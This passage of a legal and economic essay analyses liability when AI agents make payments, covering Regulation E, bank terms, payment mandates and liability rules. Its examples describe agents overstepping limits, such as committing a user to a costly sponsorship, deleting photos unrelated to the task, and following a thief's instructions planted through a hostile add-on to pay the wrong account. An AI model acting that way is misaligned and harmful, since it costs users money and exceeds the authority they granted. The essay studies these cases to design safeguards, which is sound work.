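An important exception applies when the customer gave someone an "access device", meaning a card, a password or another way into the account. If Ruth lent her nephew a debit card to buy $20 of groceries and he withdrew $500, she would bear the whole loss. She would be protected against further withdrawals only after she told the bank that he no longer had permission. The exception doesn't apply to someone who obtained the card or password by fraud or robbery.

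If a transfer is unauthorised, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it.

| When the customer reports the problem | The most they can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that a card or password was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | No limit on later transfers that a timely report would have prevented |

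If nobody lost or stole a card or password, only the 60-day deadline matters, and a customer who meets it loses nothing. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally refunds the money. It must prove that the customer authorised the transfer. Carelessness doesn't raise the caps, even if the customer wrote a PIN on the card. A bank can't use a contract to take these rights away.

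### Does an agent count as someone the customer let in?

Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the software can't be the person Ruth gave access to. This is only limited help to her, because a court would still have to decide who initiated the transfer.

Ruth bears the loss whether the agent's actions count as hers or AgentCo's. If the agent is only a tool, she initiated the transfer herself, just as if she had typed in the account number. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly when it held that Perplexity's users entered Amazon's store themselves, with the help of a tool. If the actions are AgentCo's instead, the exception applies because AgentCo is an organisation to which Ruth gave her login.

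Ruth's best argument is that the thief initiated the transfer by taking control of the agent. She never gave the thief access, and she got no benefit, since the plumber is still unpaid. BankCo would reply that the thief never had her password and only tricked software she had chosen, much as a swindler might trick a human assistant into paying a false invoice. BankCo would also point out that she approved the payment. Regulation E generally doesn't protect customers who are deceived into making a payment themselves. Her argument would be stronger if the hijacked agent had paid without asking her to approve, so the confirmation prompt meant to protect her could prevent her from getting a refund.

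When an agent makes a mistake and no attacker is involved, the customer will usually bear the loss. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) describes an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets. The customer may struggle to show that they received no benefit, because they have the nuggets. Lande, a lawyer writing for banks, worries about the opposite result, that banks will unwittingly insure their customers against bad software. Regulation E also lets customers dispute an "incorrect" transfer, but a bank that sent the money exactly as instructed can argue that it made no error.

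### Credit cards

US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, and the card networks generally waive that too. The protection does not cover purchases by someone who has, or appears to have, the cardholder's authority, so it may not cover those made by an agent with the user's permission to shop. A Citibank store-card agreement, for instance, makes customers pay for purchases by people they let use the account, "even if you did not intend to be responsible".

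Credit cards are more useful than bank transfers when the seller is at fault. A customer can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or weren't what the seller agreed to supply, and can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. With a bank transfer, the money has already left the customer's account. A credit card is therefore safer for someone using an agent, although many plumbers don't accept cards.

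### Refunds in Europe

EU payment rules normally require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record that someone used the customer's login doesn't by itself prove that the customer authorised the payment. But customers must keep their passwords safe, and a bank could argue that giving one to an agent was grossly negligent.

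European banks generally have to ask for two separate proofs of identity before sending money online, and tie that approval to a specific amount and payee, so an agent with only Ruth's password would need her to approve the payment. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before sending a transfer in euros. That check would probably have flagged the thief's account. However, the agent might click through a warning on the web page it was operating, so the bank should send the warning to the customer's phone.

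The EU also licenses companies that start payments from customers' bank accounts, and requires them to carry insurance or a similar guarantee. If an unauthorised payment goes through one of these companies, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the company if it was responsible. This is a good model for agents because the customer gets a refund without having to work out which company failed.

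In the United Kingdom, Ruth could probably get her money back even if she had authorised the payment. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into sending domestic transfers, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Ruth meant to pay the plumber and saw the plumber's name, so she has a good argument that the thief deceived her about who would receive the money. BankCo could deduct up to £100, or refuse if she had been grossly negligent. Because the receiving bank pays half, it has a reason to look for accounts run by thieves.

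### The banks' terms

American banks have been moving the other way. The March 18 version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) covered agents, months before Muse and dots. If customers let an agent use their login, the bank treats the agent's actions "as if they were taken by you personally". Customers are responsible even when the agent misunderstands them or exceeds its authority. They must monitor the agent and keep proof of when they withdrew its permission. According to ActuIA, the bank warned customers on October 13 that they would bear such losses.

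Citi (2026) added a section on agents to its online agreement in November. Citi cautions customers against using other companies' agents and treats anything such an agent does as authorised. If the login leaks from the agent to someone else, Citi treats what that person does as authorised too. These terms don't apply to Citi's own AI tools, so the same mistake could cost a customer more when another company's agent makes it.

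PNC changed its terms and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning in the same week as Citi's update, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026). The banks said they wouldn't reverse payments that automated assistants had started, even if the payments were mistakes. Wells Fargo's terms took effect on November 24, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

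PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that several banks would let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own. Blocking agents is difficult. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes banks finding unvetted agents inside customers' accounts, often because the customers had handed over their usernames and passwords. JPMorgan Chase's website terms require agents to identify themselves, but an agent that logs in as the customer may not do so.

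### Why the banks object to agents

Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise. The bank also worries that customers won't be able to trace money an agent has moved. JPMorgan Chase fears thousands of "rogue agents" and is building its own protective tools.

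Banks' concerns about refunding agents' mistakes are reasonable. A bank didn't choose the agent, can't inspect it and doesn't know what the customer told it. If banks had to refund every mistake an agent made, they would be insuring products that other companies sell.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move idle money to an account that pays more interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm unconnected with Apollo Research, that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. Letting agents read balances but not move money helps banks keep these deposits as well as protecting customers from theft.

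### Can a bank write its own definition of "authorised"?

Because customers can't sign away their rights under Regulation E, a bank can't make a transfer authorised just by calling it authorised. Citi's clause on leaked passwords looks the most vulnerable. A hacker who steals Ruth's password from AgentCo and logs in directly is someone she never gave access to. Even if she was careless to share the password with AgentCo, she is still protected.

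The clauses on an agent's own mistakes are closer to existing law, since customers already bear the loss when someone they gave account access to does more than they authorized. Citi's clause has an exception for "applicable law", so the bank may have to reimburse customers in some cases where its terms appear to rule that out. Customers who overlook the exception may never ask for reimbursement.

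The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, has long argued that Regulation E should also protect people whom criminals trick into sending money. That change would help Ruth no matter who counted as having initiated her payment.

Courts may take a long time to settle these questions. According to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, lawyers expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation. But JPMorgan Chase's agreement sends most disputes over its digital services to private arbitration and bars class actions, unless the customer opts out within 60 days. Customers can still use a small claims court, which would suit a loss of $1,800, but a ruling there wouldn't bind other courts.

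Regulators have so far responded differently. Albu reports that they privately welcomed the limits on access, and that officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance this year, while state attorneys general asked Congress not to leave it out. At the November conference, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses onto customers.

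### How agents can prove what the user wanted

Technology companies are trying to give banks and shops the evidence they lack. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in September 2025, records the user's instructions in *mandates*, digital documents that the user signs with a secret key, usually stored on their phone. As with signed add-ons, anyone who receives a mandate can check that nobody has altered it.

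Other companies' systems do parts of the same job. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop verify which agent is visiting, and another Visa service compares a payment with the user's instructions. Mastercard issues replacement card numbers tied to a particular agent and the user's consent. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol gives the seller a payment token with a maximum amount and an expiry date.

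Suppose a user wants an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. Under Google's original design, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

1. **The instruction.** The agent drafts a mandate for two good seats at a named concert, for no more than $200, valid until Friday.
2. **The signature.** The user's phone displays these terms. The user approves them with a fingerprint, and the phone signs the mandate.
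3. **The offer.** When the tickets go on sale, the seller sends the agent a list of what it will supply and the price. The seller signs this list, called a cart.
4. **The comparison.** The agent checks the cart against the mandate. If the user is available, they can sign the exact cart. Otherwise the agent may go ahead only if the cart fits the mandate.
5. **The payment.** The card network and the bank receive a separate mandate showing that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. The bank can approve the payment, refuse it or ask the user to confirm.
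6. **The record.** The parties keep the signed documents in case of a dispute.

| Dispute | What the signed documents establish |
|---|---|
| The user denies having ordered tickets | The user's key signed the order, though someone else may have had the phone |
| The agent spent $260 | The purchase broke the $200 limit |
| The seller charged more than it had offered | The price in the signed cart |
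| The tickets never arrived | What the seller promised, but not what it delivered |
| The seats were behind a pillar | Very little, because "good seats" is vague |
| A fake seller tricked the user into signing | The signature is genuine, so the documents look like those of an honest sale |

Mandates are therefore best at settling disputes about numbers and dates. They are weaker when the user words an instruction badly. A stricter format can't fully solve this, because people use agents partly to avoid specifying every detail. A user who was deceived into signing may be worse off with a mandate than without one, because the bank has strong evidence of consent.

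A mandate also doesn't determine who bears the loss. If the agent spent $260, the documents show that it exceeded its limit, but under Regulation E the customer who gave it access may still bear the loss. The card networks could change this in their rules, for example by making the agent maker refund any purchase that breaks a mandate. That would give the agent maker a strong reason to make the comparison in the fourth step reliable.

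### Ruth's $1,800

Suppose first that BankCo has adopted terms like Citi's. The bank would treat the payment as authorised and refuse a refund. Ruth could argue that Regulation E overrides those terms because the thief initiated the transfer through her agent. If she won and had reported the loss within 60 days of her statement, she would recover at least $1,300, and possibly all $1,800. But she gave the agent her login and approved the payment, so she would more likely lose.

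The mismatch between the plumber's name and the thief's account number might not help her either. Under Citi's agreement, a transfer may be final even if the account number doesn't belong to the named payee, and BankCo could have similar terms. The United States also has no general equivalent of the euro area's check that the payee's name matches the account.

Suppose Ruth had signed a mandate to pay $1,800 to her plumber, by name. If nobody checked that name against the owner of the receiving account, the money would still reach the thief. The mandate would prove that she never agreed to pay the thief, which would strengthen a claim that AgentCo's software had not followed her instructions. It would help less against BankCo, because proof that the agent exceeded its authority doesn't entitle her to a refund if the law treats the agent as someone she gave access to her account.

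Adding the account number to the mandate wouldn't help if the hijacked agent filled it in, as with a token for a single payment. BankCo could then use the signed mandate as evidence against her. The plumber would need to sign the invoice too, as the ticket seller signs the cart. Any change to the account number would then invalidate the plumber's signature, and BankCo could refuse the payment before the money left. Card protocols can require online shops to sign, but a plumber who emails invoices would need software that signs them automatically.

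## How should responsibility be divided?

Ruth's claim for a refund depended on who initiated the payment, which has little to do with who could have prevented the theft. Economists who study accidents start with prevention, looking for the rule that minimizes the combined cost of harm and precautions. They treat compensating the victim as a separate goal.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

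Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, proposed that whoever could prevent an accident at the lowest cost, the *cheapest cost avoider*, should be liable for it. As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to minimise the costs of injuries, of avoiding them, of spreading risk and of running the legal system. He preferred simple strict liability rules to arguments about fault.

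In his economics survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Shavell points out that Calabresi's test assumes one party's precaution would be enough to prevent the accident. One precaution is seldom enough with agents, because scanners miss some hostile add-ons and confirmation prompts fail to stop some thefts. If several precautions are worth having, a good rule gives each party that can help a reason to act.

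### A worked example

Suppose a million people use AgentCo's agent with add-ons from RegistryCo, and hostile add-ons cause 500 thefts of $2,000 each a year (all figures here are invented). RegistryCo could stop 60% of the thefts by scanning add-ons, for $150,000. AgentCo could stop half of the remaining thefts by asking users to confirm the payee's account details, for $100,000. Users could also check everything the agent does, which would stop 30% of the thefts still left but take $5 worth of each user's time.

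| Precautions | Thefts left | Losses | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Confirmation | 250 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Scanning | 200 | $400,000 | $150,000 | $550,000 |
| Scanning and confirmation | 100 | $200,000 | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Both, plus user vigilance | 70 | $140,000 | $5,250,000 | $5,390,000 |

Both companies should act. If AgentCo already asks for confirmation, scanning by RegistryCo prevents a further $300,000 in losses and costs $150,000. If RegistryCo already scans, confirmation prevents a further $200,000 and costs $100,000. It is unclear which company should be responsible under Calabresi's test, because AgentCo's precaution is cheaper but RegistryCo's reduces total costs more. Requiring only one company to act would give up the net savings from the other's precaution.

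User vigilance costs more than it saves. Without any precautions, the average user loses $1 a year to theft, and spending $5 on vigilance saves only 30 cents of that. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in the *Encyclopedia of Law & Economics*, describe a test for negligence from the American judge Learned Hand, under which people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Users who skip the $5 of vigilance aren't careless by that test. A cheaper precaution, such as not connecting a bank account to an agent that only manages a calendar, could still be worthwhile.

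### What each rule would lead the companies to do

Assume for now that each company cares only about its own costs, can pay what it owes and makes no deals with the other.

| Rule | What the companies do | Total cost | Who bears the remaining thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Neither acts | $1,000,000 | Users |
| Strict liability for AgentCo | AgentCo adds confirmation | $600,000 | AgentCo |
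| Strict liability for RegistryCo | RegistryCo scans | $550,000 | RegistryCo |
| Strict liability, 60% AgentCo and 40% RegistryCo | AgentCo adds confirmation | $600,000 | Both companies |
| Negligence, with courts expecting both precautions | Both act | $450,000 | Users |

Splitting strict liability weakens both companies' incentives because, as Shavell explains, a company that pays only part of a loss gets only part of the benefit of preventing it. If AgentCo bore 60% and RegistryCo 40%, then once AgentCo had added confirmation, scanning would cost RegistryCo $150,000 but reduce its own liability by only $120,000. If the shares were reversed, RegistryCo would scan but AgentCo wouldn't add confirmation. With an equal split, each company would only break even by acting if the other also acted.

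A negligence rule avoids this problem. If RegistryCo scanned but AgentCo carelessly omitted confirmation, AgentCo could owe the full $400,000 in remaining losses. Even if a court made it pay only for the thefts that confirmation would have stopped, it would owe $200,000, twice the cost of the precaution. RegistryCo has the same reason to scan. But if both companies take their precautions, the last 100 victims get nothing, because neither company was careless.

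In practice, companies may not know each other's costs. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) show that when either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither knows which of them a court will hold liable, each may leave the precaution to the other, since one party's care reduces the liability of both. They find that fines can work better than liability because a regulator can impose them before anyone is harmed. Their analysis assumes an ideal regulator, but a fine for payment prompts that omit the account number would be fairly easy to enforce.

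### How contracts and reputation change the result

Making only AgentCo liable could still lead to both precautions. After adding confirmation, AgentCo would still owe $500,000 for thefts, and scanning would reduce that by $300,000. AgentCo could pay RegistryCo anything between $150,000 and $300,000 to scan, and both would gain. Such a deal is harder to reach when many agent makers use the same registry, because each would rather let the others pay.

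*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a similar bargain between a model provider and the companies that build on its model. The provider isn't liable for accidents, but the companies may pay it to make the model safer.

Contracts with users can undo these incentives. Suppose AgentCo is strictly liable but its terms cap each claim at $240. Going without confirmation would cost it $120,000 a year, while adding confirmation would cost $160,000, including $60,000 for the remaining claims. AgentCo would therefore leave confirmation out, even though adding it would save users $440,000 in losses above the cap.

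A company might also act to protect its reputation. With no scanning, confirmation prevents 250 thefts for $100,000, so AgentCo would add it if each theft cost more than $400 in lost business. Once RegistryCo scans, confirmation prevents only 100 thefts, so each would have to cost AgentCo more than $1,000.

Reputation encourages companies to make safer agents only if people can tell which agents are safer. Shavell shows that if customers know each product's risk, companies take the right precautions even without liability, because customers pay less for riskier products. If customers know only the average risk, a careful company can't charge more for its care. Customers who underestimate the risk may turn down a warranty that is worth its price. Bystanders don't choose the agent, so competition for customers gives them little protection.

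### Strict liability or negligence?

Strict liability is easier for a court to apply because the court only has to measure the loss and establish its cause. It also rewards precautions that outsiders can't easily judge, such as AgentCo testing its filters thoroughly.

Strict liability can also discourage activities that aren't worth their risks. Schäfer and Schönenberger give an example that could apply to a new agent feature. Suppose the feature is worth $100, proper precautions cost $80 and it still causes $30 of harm on average. Under negligence, a company that takes the precautions doesn't pay for the harm, so it gains $20 and launches the feature, even though the precautions and harm together cost more than the feature is worth. Under strict liability, the company would also pay for the harm, so it would lose $10 and not launch the feature.

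The main objection is that users who expect full compensation have less reason to limit what they entrust to an agent. Courts can reduce payments to careless users, but they will miss some carelessness. Whom the law makes strictly liable also matters, as it does with the draft CLAIM Act, because ModelCo couldn't have changed AgentCo's payment prompt.

Negligence is fairer to a company that has taken every reasonable precaution, but courts have to decide which precautions are reasonable. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a "reasonable AI developer" standard based on what a prudent expert would do. Courts would examine how robust a system's safeguards are, how it provides for human oversight and what limits the developer placed on its training. This gives them something concrete to assess, but experts' views of good practice can change within months.

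An unclear standard can also make companies too cautious, as Shavell notes. AgentCo might ask users to approve every action to protect itself in court, and users would soon approve the prompts without reading them.

Legal costs are another problem. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Those estimates are old and cover much larger injuries, but a dispute between experts over Ruth's $1,800 could easily cost more than she lost. Strict liability would make each claim simpler but would probably also lead to more claims.

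### Looking at how the user and the agent interacted

Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that courts should ask where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. If the user directs each step, the software is a tool, and ordinary rules on defects and warnings would apply. If the user and the agent plan together, liability would depend on which of them chose the harmful step. If the agent pursues an aim that the user never set, which Yao calls *autonomous drift*, the developer would be strictly liable.

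In one of Yao's cases, based on a *New York Times* report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers he couldn't pay that much, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. The client sets the goal but doesn't control the work, and usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. On this view, asking the agent for meetings didn't authorise a five-figure commitment, and the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if the agent had no spending cap or confirmation step. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to spend could share the blame.

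To classify a harmful step, a court would check the agent's log for four things:

- whether the user set a goal
- whether a chain of actions connects that goal to the harmful step
- whether the step was within the agent's stated functions and permissions
- whether it was high-risk and went ahead without confirmation

Ruth's payment was a means to her goal, but the prompt didn't show her where the money was going, so she didn't knowingly approve the recipient. AgentCo would probably be liable for a badly designed prompt. Deleting her photographs had no connection to paying a plumber, so it looks like drift, and her general permission to manage files shouldn't excuse it.

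This describes what Ruth agreed to better than a bank's rule that treats every action by her agent as hers. However, none of Yao's four cases involves an attacker. "Drift" is a misleading word for an agent following a thief's instructions, and the approach gives no way to divide the loss between RegistryCo and AgentCo when both let those instructions through.

Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An agent would have to describe high-risk actions and get confirmation, show its sources and uncertainty, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A court could verify these features without understanding how the model works. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to the prompts and that no one has yet tested the approach against court decisions.

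### Making one company pay first

Under *joint liability*, a victim can collect the whole loss from any company responsible for it, and the companies then settle their shares among themselves. EU product liability law already works this way when several companies are liable for the same damage. Ruth could claim from AgentCo without first proving how much of the loss was RegistryCo's fault.

The best objection is that the richest company may end up paying for everyone else's carelessness. How the final bill is divided also affects prevention. Fixed percentages would bring back the problem with the 60/40 split, while shares based on fault would work more like a negligence rule.

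Even so, AgentCo is better placed than Ruth to pursue RegistryCo. If RegistryCo is a small non-profit, it may not be able to pay. Shavell explains that the threat of liability has less effect on someone who can't afford to pay, and that one remedy is to hold a second party liable if it can influence the first. AgentCo can influence RegistryCo because it decides which registries and add-ons its agent accepts.

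For small consumer losses, the commercial agent maker should therefore pay first and then claim from any company whose carelessness contributed to the loss. The industry rule that each component has one accountable party could help the companies settle those claims. It would be unfair to make volunteers who publish a free agent, such as OpenClaw, pay first, because they earn nothing to pay claims with.

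### Should insurance be compulsory?

Requiring agent makers to carry insurance would help victims when a company can't pay. In the worked example, if both companies acted, covering the remaining thefts would cost 20 cents per user a year, plus the insurer's expenses.

Insurance may also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. Insurers can counter this by charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them, but to do so they need to know how careful each company is. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance can improve safety if insurers can see what precautions companies take, but can make things worse if they can't.

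Insurers don't yet know much about agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from businesses' agents is covered by general insurance priced without agents in mind, known as "silent coverage". Some insurers are now excluding AI losses. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one faulty model could lead to claims from many customers at once. Trout and colleagues recommend using safety tests and audits to set premiums, because agents are improving so quickly that past claims soon become a poor guide.

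The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, but his earlier work doesn't support compulsory insurance for losses like Ruth's. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout argues that insurers can do less to improve safety when the risks are small or the victims are customers, because competition already gives companies some reason to be careful. He prefers a narrow requirement for major AI developers to insure against catastrophes. Compulsory insurance for consumer agents could still ensure that victims get paid, but it may not prevent many thefts.

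### Safe harbours for certified practice

A *safe harbour* protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a published standard. Companies then know what they have to do, which could encourage them to pay for precautions they would otherwise leave out. Zhang and Xu suggest a related system in which certified agents get protected access to websites, but they don't propose freeing certified agents from liability.

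Companies may do only what the certificate requires. If it required a payment prompt but didn't require the prompt to show the account number, AgentCo could have been certified when Ruth lost her money.

A limited safe harbour would be safer than full protection, which would leave Ruth with the loss because AgentCo had passed an audit. Certification could protect AgentCo from fines or extra damages, but AgentCo would still have to refund stolen money. The protection could also end if AgentCo learned of a new attack and failed to respond. With these limits, AgentCo would still have a reason to look for better precautions.

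### Why every proposal needs records

None of these rules can work if nobody can establish what happened.

| Proposal | What the records must show |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | That the company's product caused the loss |
| Negligence | Which precaution was missing and whether it would have helped |
| Yao's approach | What the user authorised and where the agent departed from it |
| Joint liability | How much each company contributed, so that they can settle up |
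| Compulsory insurance | How often agents fail, and which precautions reduce losses |
| Safe harbour | That the agent met the standard when the loss occurred |

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that proposals to insure agents often assume that an estimate of losses is already available. It tries to estimate those losses from observed agent behaviour, the agent's setting and what its customers stand to lose.

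The company that keeps the logs may also be the one the victim sues, so Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence against the company that controlled them. This works for Muse and dots, which run on their makers' computers. It works less well for OpenClaw, because the log may be on the user's laptop, and the user may have deleted it without realising it mattered.

### Can a formula divide responsibility?

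Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want agents to automatically record each action's *provenance*, meaning which people, models and add-ons contributed to it and how. They argue that testing parts separately isn't enough, because add-ons that each pass review can still do harm in combination.

They measure a party's contribution by comparing the probability of the harm, given what happened, with its probability if that party's relevant decisions had been removed:

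contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, without that party's decisions)

The formula then excludes parties that couldn't reasonably have foreseen the harm and scales the remaining contributions into shares. Institutions such as regulators can receive a share if they could have closed a gap in responsibility but failed to.

Suppose the worked example's percentages apply to the theft from Ruth, AddOnDev is the thief, and no one else contributed. The theft would not have happened without the hostile add-on, so AddOnDev's contribution is 1. Scanning would have had a 60% chance of stopping it, so RegistryCo's is 0.6, and AgentCo's is 0.5. These add up to 2.1 because each precaution could have stopped the same theft. If Ruth's $1,800 is divided in proportion to these contributions, AddOnDev owes $857, RegistryCo $514 and AgentCo $429.

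Ruth can't find AddOnDev, so if each party paid only its own share, she would lose $857. Measuring contributions therefore doesn't settle who should pay. Joint liability would let her recover the full amount and leave the companies to bear the thief's share.

The probabilities are also hard to know. Hu and colleagues describe their measure as a theoretical guide that can't be observed directly. In early experiments on four sets of agent tasks, their monitors were better than chance, and better than language models without special training, at predicting which runs would fail. Such predictions could help stop an agent in time, but they don't prove who caused the failure. In one example, Hu and colleagues treat a badly aimed search as the add-on developer's failure to set limits. That may be right, but it is their interpretation rather than something the monitor measured.

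They would also require testing every combination of components that might run together. ClawHub had about 65,000 skills in June, which makes more than two billion possible pairs. Even if only a tiny fraction ever ran together, nobody could test them all in advance.

British banks already refund many deceived customers without working out which technology company was at fault. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate the importance of provenance by calling it the "necessary condition" for responsible agents. Good provenance records matter more for preventing the next theft and settling claims between companies than for refunding customers.

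### When several companies' agents work together

The case for compulsory records is strongest when one company's agent passes work to another's. Suppose Ruth's agent sends the plumber's invoice to a second company's agent, which reads the details and returns the wrong account number. Each company can blame the other unless a record of the exchange shows a court where the number changed.

Srinivasan's proposed log of handoffs would show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. The technology partly exists, since OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published common formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls across several systems. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, similarly call for a chain of records from the original data to the final effect, with an entry for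 every handoff.

A legal requirement makes sense because companies may not keep these records voluntarily. A company's log can be used as proof of its own fault, and the chain of records is complete only if every company takes part. The requirement would burden small developers more, so it could start with payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

### The privacy cost of logging a person's life

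A complete log of a personal agent's activity would be one of the most revealing documents about its user. It could contain their messages, medical appointments, purchases and family arguments. It would also include messages from other people who never agreed to the agent's use. A thief might learn more from the log than from any single account, and an opponent in a lawsuit might ask a court for it.

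Yao would have companies preserve prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and system state. For an agent that reads email all day, that could mean storing much of the mailbox. Hu and colleagues respond to objections about cost and conflicting values but don't discuss this objection in their main argument.

Most disputes can be settled with a small part of the log. For Ruth's payment, the useful facts are the account number on the invoice, the number sent to the bank, the name and version of the add-on, and what the prompt showed her. AgentCo could keep these for as long as she can bring a claim, and delete the rest of her email from the log within days unless she reports a problem. However, the deleted text might be the only evidence of a hidden instruction that nobody noticed at first.

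Encryption can reduce that risk. The full log could stay on the user's device, or in the cloud under a key that only the user holds. AgentCo would keep a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log that would no longer match if anyone altered it. Ruth could then disclose the relevant part, and a court could check that it was genuine. But if she lost the key, she would lose the evidence, so AgentCo should still keep the basic payment record. The law should also bar AgentCo from using these records for advertising or to train its models. Otherwise, a rule meant to protect users would give companies another reason to collect their data.
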